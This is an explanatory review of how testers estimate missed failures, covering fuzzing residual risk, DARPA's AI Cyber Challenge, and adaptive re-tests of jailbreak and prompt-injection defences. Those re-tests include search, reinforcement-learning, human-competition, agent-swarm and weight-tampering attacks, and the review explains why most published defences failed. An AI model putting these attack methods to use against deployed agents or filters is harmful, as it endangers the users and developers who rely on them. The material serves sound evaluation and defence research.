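Benchmarks measure the share of known bugs a fuzzer finds, but a tester of a new program doesn't know how many bugs it contains. Ecologists surveying insects in a rain forest have a similar problem, because their sample usually lacks many rare species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating fuzzing as the same sort of survey. Each test input is like a captured insect, and its species is whatever the tester records about it, such as the path it takes through the program.

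The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, an online textbook chapter, teaches testers to use it when a campaign has found no vulnerabilities. Suppose a fuzzer has tried n inputs, and f₁ of the species appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is then about

f₁/n.

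To see why, suppose we shuffle the n inputs and look at the last one. It is the first of its species only if no other input belongs to that species. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so the chance that the last one reveals a new species is f₁/n. The next input should have almost the same chance.

The algebra gives the same result. If species i has probability pᵢ, the next input is new with probability

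p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + …

because species i must be absent from the first n inputs and then appear. The expected number of species seen exactly once is

n·p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻¹ + n·p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ⁻¹ + …

Dividing this by n gives the first expression, except that the exponent is n − 1 instead of n, which makes the estimate very slightly too high on average.

Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs without a crash and has seen 50 paths exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. Böhme calls the chance that the next input triggers a bug, after a search has found none, the residual risk. If any input that triggers a bug would also take a new path, the residual risk is at most about 1 in 20,000. It is usually far lower, because most new paths are harmless.

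This is a risk per input, not the probability that the program has a bug. Even if the bound fell to 1 in 100 million, a fuzzer that ran 1,000 inputs per second could find a bug about every 28 hours. The estimate also does not show how many bugs remain, because one bug with a probability of 1 in a million contributes as much to the risk as a thousand bugs with a probability of 1 in a billion each.

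If the fuzzer draws every input independently from the same distribution, the rule of three gives a tighter bound. A million inputs without a crash put the failure probability below 3 in a million at 95% confidence, compared with the Good–Turing estimate of 50 in a million. But coverage-guided fuzzers change their distribution as they run, which violates that assumption. The rate of new discoveries is then useful because each discovery can lead the fuzzer to bugs it previously had almost no chance of finding.

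#### The estimate applies to one fuzzer

All the probabilities in these formulas depend on how the fuzzer chooses inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that the estimate covers only an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and uses a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency.

A fuzzer that guesses widths uniformly at random has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance per guess of triggering the libpng bug, so a low residual risk is correct for that fuzzer. But someone who reads the code can work out the right width with a little arithmetic. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't reflect this, because it depends on the number of species seen once, and a bug with no similar but easier neighbours adds nothing to that number.

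Attempts to estimate the total face the same limit. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) study how much of a program's code a fuzzer could ever reach, and note that an efficient way to determine this precisely would solve software verification. Ecologists estimate the total number of species with formulas related to capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between samples. In fuzzing, these formulas tend to underestimate the total. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a systematic test of their reliability. Even a correct estimate of reachable code would not tell testers how many bugs it contains.

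### Errors that push the estimate up or down

#### Coverage-guided fuzzing makes it too low

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of finding each species stays the same, but coverage-guided fuzzing is designed to change those chances. Once the fuzzer keeps an input that passes a difficult check, it can start from that input and reach the code behind the check far more often.

Suppose a fuzzer has run 100 million inputs, and a million inputs ago it saved a seed that opened a new part of the program. If 20 paths have appeared exactly once, all in the last million inputs, the standard estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is 20 in 100 million, or 1 in 5 million. The last million inputs alone give 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000, which is 100 times higher. Including the older inputs makes the estimate too low because they had almost no chance of reaching the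 new code.

Böhme's first study found that this bias shrank as AFL ran longer and that the estimates performed reasonably well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided fuzzing. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

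They developed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts species only from the time the fuzzer added one of its most recent seeds. The Mean Local estimator calculates a separate risk for each seed, then averages these risks, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that seed. Mean Local performed best, while Reset still sometimes gave estimates that were too low. Neither correction can account for a seed the fuzzer has not yet found.

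#### Linked pieces of code make it too high

Another error occurs when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. One input may run thousands of pieces, and if it enters a rarely used part of the program, the pieces it runs there all appear for the first time together. The formula f₁/n then estimates the expected number of new pieces per input, which can be far higher than the chance that an input reveals anything new.

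Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* in which the 100th input enters such a region. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They correct this by counting the inputs that contain at least one piece found in no other input. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100.

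Lee and Böhme tested the correction on eight real programs, with coverage guidance turned off so that the fuzzer's distribution stayed fixed. At each checkpoint they made an estimate, then ran the fuzzer for the same number of inputs again and counted how many showed something new. The table gives results from one run on FreeType, a font library, and one on libpng. The three counts in each row have the same denominator, so they can be compared directly.

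| Program and time | Pieces seen once (standard estimate) | Inputs with such a piece (corrected estimate) | Later inputs that showed something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType, 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| FreeType, 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| FreeType, 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |
| libpng, 1 hour | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| libpng, 6 hours | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| libpng, 24 hours | 6 | 6 | 3 |

For FreeType, the standard estimate was seven times too high after a day, while the corrected one was almost exactly right. For libpng, neither estimate was reliable once new discoveries became rare, because there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Across the eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was about one fifth of the standard one's.

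An overestimate is safe but can waste a lot of time. For the database program SQLite, the chance of seeing something new fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes and the standard one after almost six hours. Both estimates were far too late for libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, the right time to stop was after 1.6 minutes, but the two estimates took more than nine hours and more than 13 hours to reach that threshold.

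Lee and Böhme also tested the estimates against actual bugs in four programs. The correction reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 100. However, their measure of the true risk included only bugs that their own fuzzing runs had found, so the test provides little evidence about bugs that only another method would find. Combining the correction with the Mean Local estimator for coverage-guided fuzzing lowered the error by up to a factor of 10.

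Using the original formula on coverage-guided fuzzing can introduce both errors at once, because linked code raises the estimate and the changing distribution lowers it. Without a test on the program in question, a tester has no reason to assume that the errors cancel out.

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides a more recent measure of recall. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that used language models and other tools to search for security flaws without human help. The scored projects contained 63 planted flaws, most written by hand and modelled on past ones. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

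In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later tested how many of the same flaws ordinary fuzzing could find. They ran a fuzzer on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness and repeated this three times. The table compares the results with those of the competing systems.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing | Found only by competitors | Found by neither | Fuzzer's miss rate | Relative miss rate |
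|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 21% |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 83% | 78% |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 | 46% | 39% |

The relative miss rate is lower than the true one because it leaves out the seven flaws that both searches missed. Those seven are known only from the organisers' list.

Zhang and colleagues gave the fuzzer an advantage by running it only on harnesses that could reach a flaw, whereas the competitors had to search every harness. The organisers had also made most flaws in three of the C projects easy to find, to test how well the systems repaired them. The 25% miss rate for C is therefore partly a result of the organisers' choices.

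Java was harder because the inputs often had to follow complicated formats, the sample files were poorer, and many flaws made the program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing at once. In one harness with six such flaws, the program kept hanging on an easy one and never reached the deeper ones. The reports also looked almost identical, so deduplication software could merge separate flaws into one.

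Zhang and colleagues credit language models with finding most of the 22 extra flaws. The models could read the source code, work out an unusual file format and write a program to produce a suitable input. They could also undo transformations, such as compression, that make random changes useless. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks where the system received a list of recent code changes, which narrowed down roughly where to look. The system might not do as well when searching an entire unfamiliar program.

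The competitors also missed flaws that fuzzing could find, often for mundane reasons. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crashed several systems. One flaw caused a crash only on the second attempt, so systems that checked each input once discarded correct answers. Five separate flaws in one function differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as duplicates. A more capable model would not necessarily prevent these failures in handling the results.

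The models date from 2025, so the competitors' results probably understate what current systems would add to fuzzing, but the fuzzer's own misses do not depend on the models' age.

### New flaws in software that fuzzers had already tested

The competing systems also found 25 unplanted flaws in ten open-source projects. All the scored projects were in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, although the organisers had added some for the competition. Earlier testing had therefore missed some flaws, but its recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many remain.

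At best, such finds put an upper limit on recall. Suppose fuzzing has found 1,000 flaws in a program over ten years, and a language model then finds 25 others that were there all along. The fuzzer's recall was at most 1,000/1,025, or 98%. But the 25 new flaws don't show how many are still hidden, and if there are another 5,000, recall was only 17%.

A fuzzer's measured recall also depends on how much the software has already been tested. Developers fix the bugs that fuzzers find, so those left in well-tested code are mostly ones that fuzzers are bad at finding. A fuzzer that finds none of 25 newly discovered flaws in such code has zero recall on them, but it might still find most bugs in untested code. Planted flaws avoid this selection, although the people who plant them may choose types that are unusually easy or hard to find.

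Some newly found bugs may not be ones that earlier fuzzing missed. The security vendor AISLE points out in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenSSL still yields new vulnerabilities after a decade of continuous automated testing. AISLE argues that each better tool reveals bugs that earlier tools couldn't reach, and that the supply is far from exhausted. That fits the exponential growth in the effort needed to find new bugs, but developers also add new code and new bugs every year. To count a flaw as one that fuzzing missed, an evaluator needs to know when it entered the code, whether any harness could reach it, and how long the fuzzers ran after that.

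## Language-model defences re-tested by adaptive attackers and people

Evaluators have no complete method for full-sized language models, so they judge the models' defences much as they judge defended image classifiers, by attacking the same system again with more effort.

These defences guard against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which some researchers calculate as a share of all attempts and others as the share of goals or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Only the second measure gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate.

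### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had generally used static attacks, which are fixed texts that worked on earlier models, or automated attacks with small budgets and no changes to suit the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the methods they thought most likely to succeed and adapted them to it:

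- **Search.** A language model rewrites the attack text after seeing how the target responded to earlier versions, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model learns by trial and error, in 32 sessions of five tries for each test case.
- **Gradients.** This attack, which they ran on one defence only, follows a published design that uses 500 steps of 512 queries each.
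- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defences protect agents, models that can use tools such as email and calendars. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. Each scenario pairs a task from the user with an action that the attacker wants. AgentDojo also includes a static attack, which can be compared with the search on the same model. The table covers the seven defences that developers can add to any model, and gives miss rates relative to the search.

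| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Missed by static attack | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 72% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 78% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 83% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 100% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 69% | 56% |
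| MELON | 0% | 89% | 100% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to emphasise the user's instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Four others are filters that try to recognise an attack. The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model retrained to resist injected instructions. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

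Nasr and colleagues used other benchmarks for the remaining four defences. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, and the gradient attack succeeded on 96%. Reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which retrain the model. It also got past the detector Data Sentinel every time, although its developers had reported almost no missed attacks.

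On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed in every scenario even with no defence, so a developer who used it to test a defence on that model would have seen a perfect score and learned nothing about the defence. The search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios on the undefended model.

Nasr and colleagues summarise their results as attack success rates above 90% against most defences. This is true for the models they highlight, but across all four models they tested with the seven add-on defences, the search reached 90% in only 14 of 28 combinations, and in none with GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, since the attack success rate was 47% with it and 75% without it. The size of that benefit is uncertain because they ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs. They expect that several parallel runs would break GPT-5 Mini too.

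The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, but that is a poor reason to stop testing, as the re-tests of image defences showed. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack scored badly at first, then found a few partial successes midway through training and improved rapidly, so a tester who stopped early would have recorded no successful attacks.

The twelve defences are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted material, because most of the chosen attacks cannot succeed against them. Such designs limit which tasks an agent can do, but they are a reason not to assume that attacks would succeed 90% of the time against every kind of defence.

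### Attempts, sessions and goals

Public competitions produce far more attempts than a research team can make by itself, and they show how much the success rate depends on the unit being counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025, with 22 models in 44 scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

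Participants in the competition succeeded in 3.4% of attempts. The organisers' main figure is 12.7%, because they divide successes by user sessions. Participants succeeded repeatedly on every target behaviour (each specific violation the organisers had asked for), so the rate per behaviour was 100%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent take a harmful action and kept the agent's reply from revealing it. The table shows the most and least vulnerable models.

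| Model | Attempts | Successful attempts | Behaviours with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19,600 | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12,000 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when measured by attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable when measured by behaviours. The 24 behaviours that nobody provoked in Claude Opus 4.5 may still be possible, because participants made an average of only about 320 attempts per behaviour on that model and could choose where to focus.

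Success rates per attempt can also be misleading when one compares a system with and without a defence. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, a higher share of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so anyone who found a successful text had a reason to submit many variations of it. Different people may also have attacked the two versions.

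Developers often reuse attacks from earlier competitions, which takes little effort but can miss nearly all of a strong model's failures. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A test set built from attacks on weaker models could therefore find no failures in Claude Opus 4.5, even though that model failed on at least a third of the behaviours. The organisers' public release is an extreme case, because they chose 95 attacks that had failed on every closed model.

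### People against automated search

In a study by the data company Scale AI, expert testers found many failures that automated attacks had missed. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested defended versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request, each with 30 minutes. The researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

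| Defence | Broken by automated attacks | Broken by people | Automated attacks' relative miss rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 84% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 87% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 22% |

The automated attacks made Circuit Breakers and LAT look about equally safe, but people broke LAT on far more requests than Circuit Breakers. Li and colleagues report that people broke a fourth defence, CYGNET, on 70.4% of requests, whereas its developers had reported 0% under automated attacks. The two figures come from different set-ups, so a miss rate calculated from them would be unreliable.

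The comparison doesn't show that people are inherently better at finding failures, because people could hold a conversation while the automated attacks were limited to a single message. About 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn. The automated attacks also ran with their default settings, and with several turns and more tuning they might have closed much of the gap.

The later result for Circuit Breakers supports the same conclusion. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reach a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench, compared with 51.7% for the people in Scale AI's test. If the two tests are comparable, the people missed 48% of the failures and the six automated attacks missed 92%, so the 84% in the table is too low. These figures are rough because the two teams may have used different requests and judges.

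Nasr and colleagues compared their search with human participants more closely on 29 agent scenarios that both had attempted. The participants together broke all 29. The search broke 69%, or about 20, so its relative miss rate was 31%. But hundreds of people tried many of these scenarios, while the search had one run of up to 800 queries at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than it did. Replacing the search with one skilled person would therefore have gained a tester little, because most of the extra recall came from having many people.

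### Re-tests in 2026

Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition ran six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By late 2026, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude resisted more than 99% of the attacks reused from the competition. Researchers at Google DeepMind then built a stronger automated attack and found many more failures in Google's models.

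Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and their best results, and could make 320 attempts between them. Suppose F(b) is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first b attempts succeeds. A tester who stops after b attempts then misses a share

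1 − F(b)/F(B)

of the failures that a larger budget of B attempts would have found. The table gives this share for b = 150 and B = 320, with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study, as the attacker.

| Target | Broken within 150 attempts | Broken within 320 attempts | Missed by stopping at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% | 27% |
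| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% | 27% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% | 62% |

The smaller budget was almost enough for the weakest model but missed most of the known failures in the strongest. A budget that worked well on last year's model can therefore badly underestimate its successor's failure rate. The 34% is also a lower bound, because the success rate was still rising between 150 and 320 attempts.

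The choice of attacker mattered even more for Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues found no failures in that model within 150 attempts when they used any of the three Flash models as the attacker.

The 34% counts scenarios broken after many tries, while the earlier result of under 1% counts single attacks that people had developed on other models, so comparing them does not give a miss rate. The new test also differs from real use in two ways. The attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a health reading during a tutoring session, so a model that fails here might still refuse to do something dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller test with those filters on, a different attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries, compared with 2 for an existing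 attack.

Other re-tests from 2026 also found that static attacks miss many failures, though not always as many as in the study by Nasr and colleagues. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which tested defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across defences, about half the 41.8% rate of the best adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which were among the defences that did best in the static test.

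*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) followed attacks over 500 rounds. Among defences that relied on the model's own behaviour, the strongest held for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. A 200-round test would have missed this failure. A separate filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but those attacks adapted to earlier replies, so the rule of three does not apply to that result.

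At least one defence did withstand an adaptive attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tools from outside the model. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. Progent also reduced the agent's success at its ordinary tasks from about 45% to 26%. The researchers tried only one kind of adaptive attack on one weak model, and they say the result applies only to the attacks they ran.

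### Altering the model instead of the prompt

Another way to allow for missed failures is to give the evaluator more power than an ordinary attacker has. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by changing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while answering). If a tampered model still can't do something dangerous, a prompt probably can't make the original do it either.

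They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, here knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They saved versions at different stages and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering, and measured success by accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The table shows the original model and four of the methods.

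| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Guessing would score about 25%. RR appeared to remove the knowledge almost perfectly when tested with prompts alone, but tampering brought most of it back. TAR resisted tampering best but badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

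The most effective kind of tampering was fine-tuning, here a short extra round of training with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. As a stricter test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

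Fine-tuning was therefore usually a conservative estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed one. Even the original model in the table did better under a prompt attack than under tampering. Most of the 65 models are also successive versions from the same eight training runs, so 60 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it would be for unrelated models.

Milder forms of tampering were more useful for predicting the success of prompt attacks. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text both tended to succeed on the models where prompt attacks succeeded. Che and colleagues also predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under other attacks. Including tampering modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 with prompt attacks alone to 0.83. They did not find a reliable correlation in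 a smaller experiment on jailbreaks with nine models.

Anyone can download an open model's weights and fine-tune them, so fine-tuning is a realistic attack on such a model and the result needs no downward adjustment. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of tests for such attacks. For a model that people can reach only through prompts, the fine-tuning result may greatly overstate the risk. Fine-tuning raised RR's score to 66%, while the best prompt found reached 28%. If no better prompt exists, the fine-tuning result is 38 percentage points too high.

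Part of that gap may be failures that a better prompt would expose. Li and colleagues had people attack another version of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned biology through RMU. Their success rate at recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The questions were open-ended rather than multiple choice, so the result can't be compared directly with the 34% and 57% in the table. But it suggests that automated prompt attacks are a poor guide to what prompts can achieve, and that some of the apparent overstatement is real risk.

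### Stating the attacker's budget

A success rate under heavy adaptive attack can be higher than the rate real attackers reach. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants in their competition saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas real attackers would often have to guess both. The researchers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but a more persistent or skilful search with the same information could still exceed those rates.

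Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. They consider a defence insecure even if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors. That standard suits a system that well-funded attackers will target. For a shopping assistant with little to steal, the share of scenarios that fail within 20 attempts may be more useful. Each failure rate is a valid estimate only for the attack budget used to measure it.

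An attacker's budget includes more than the number of attempts. The table shows how other advantages changed the share of scenarios broken. The search on MELON had up to 800 queries per scenario, and the attacks on Gemini had 150.

| Advantage given to the attacker | Target | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the defence works | MELON on Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 95% |
| A stronger attacking model (Gemini 4 Argon instead of 3.8 Flash) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% |
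| Learning from successes in earlier scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 95% |
| Sight of the target's private reasoning | Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 8% |

Reports of human testing should also give the number of people, their hours and what they knew about the defence. Without these details, a statement that "experts" tested a model is hard to interpret. The Scale AI team gave each person 30 minutes per request, and successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. A criminal who wants one particular answer could spend days on it.

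Limiting attempts in the deployed product does not necessarily limit how many attempts an attacker can make in total. Someone can develop an attack on a different, unmonitored model and use it on the real target only once it works. After the 2025 competition, the organisers replayed selected successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. One query per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. A company that blocks users after ten suspicious messages would still be exposed to those attacks, even though finding them took the participants 1.8 million attempts.

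## Rare failures: small samples and large-scale use

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 ordinary queries. A test of 1,000 queries will find no failures about 90% of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.905. If people then send the chatbot ten million queries, they will get about 1,000 dangerous answers. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would be compatible with as many as 30,000.

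Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses is simple, but *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that it assumes independent uses under fixed conditions. Measuring the rate is harder. A tester needs about ten failures to estimate it to within roughly 30%, which takes 100,000 queries on average if the rate is 1 in 10,000. Researchers have therefore tried to learn about rare failures from much smaller tests. Some deliberately provoke failures and then correct the estimate to account for this, while others extrapolate from queries that came close to failing.

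### Turning a guided search into a frequency estimate

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two kinds of agent that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a human body and failed if the body fell over. Before each run, the tester could choose the shape of the track or the body's initial pose.

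They trained a small network to predict the risk of failure given the starting conditions. The finished agents failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they trained it on records of earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often. To find a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the expected number of runs before the first failure, as a median over five agents of each kind.

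| Agent | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

A random test of the standing agent would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, which is more runs than the agent had in all of its training. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the poses that had caused falls during training. This took 10,000 runs to find a failure in the median case, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others.

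The guided search caused about one failure in 33 runs, but nobody should report that as a frequency rate. It is roughly 3,000 times the rate in random runs, because the search picks hard poses. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If starting condition x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the guided test, the estimate is the average over all runs of

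(p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if the agent failed, 0 if it did not).

For example, suppose 1% of poses are hard, the agent falls in 1% of the runs that start from them, and it never falls otherwise. The true rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester starts half of all runs from hard poses, 50 times their usual share. In 10,000 runs the agent falls about 50 times. Each fall counts as 1/50 of a failure, so the estimate is one failure in 10,000 runs, which is correct. Random testing would produce about one fall on average in the same number of runs, and often none.

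The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) as long as the guided test can reach every kind of failure, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the agent also falls in 1 in 10,000 runs from the supposedly easy poses, which doubles the true rate to 2 in 10,000. The tester's 5,000 easy runs would include no such fall 61% of the time, leaving the estimate at about half the true rate. If one did occur, it would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 3 in 10,000.

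Uesato and colleagues needed 750 guided runs to estimate the driving agent's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 random runs. For the standing agent, they needed 15,000 guided runs instead of 510,000 random ones, a 34-fold reduction. This is far smaller than the reduction in runs needed to find a first failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways an agent can fail, not just one.

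The method depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in similar ways to the final one. If the predictor misses a kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

#### Rare answers from a language model

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a harmful answer may be a rare outcome of an ordinary query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to these random choices. They make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then sample from this altered model. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

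Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's activations and word probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask in their own words.

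### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events in very small language models. They asked how often a model would produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random text of a certain kind. They ran each model 4.3 billion times to establish the tokens' true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

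Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for input texts that made the target token likely, then weighted the results. Another method recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for such texts. It split each set of activations into two parts, one in a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else, then combined every part of the first type with every part of the second. From 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would make the model output the target token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

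Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find a text that triggers the rare output, so it can fail for the same reasons as any attack. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to calculate because hashes behave like random numbers.

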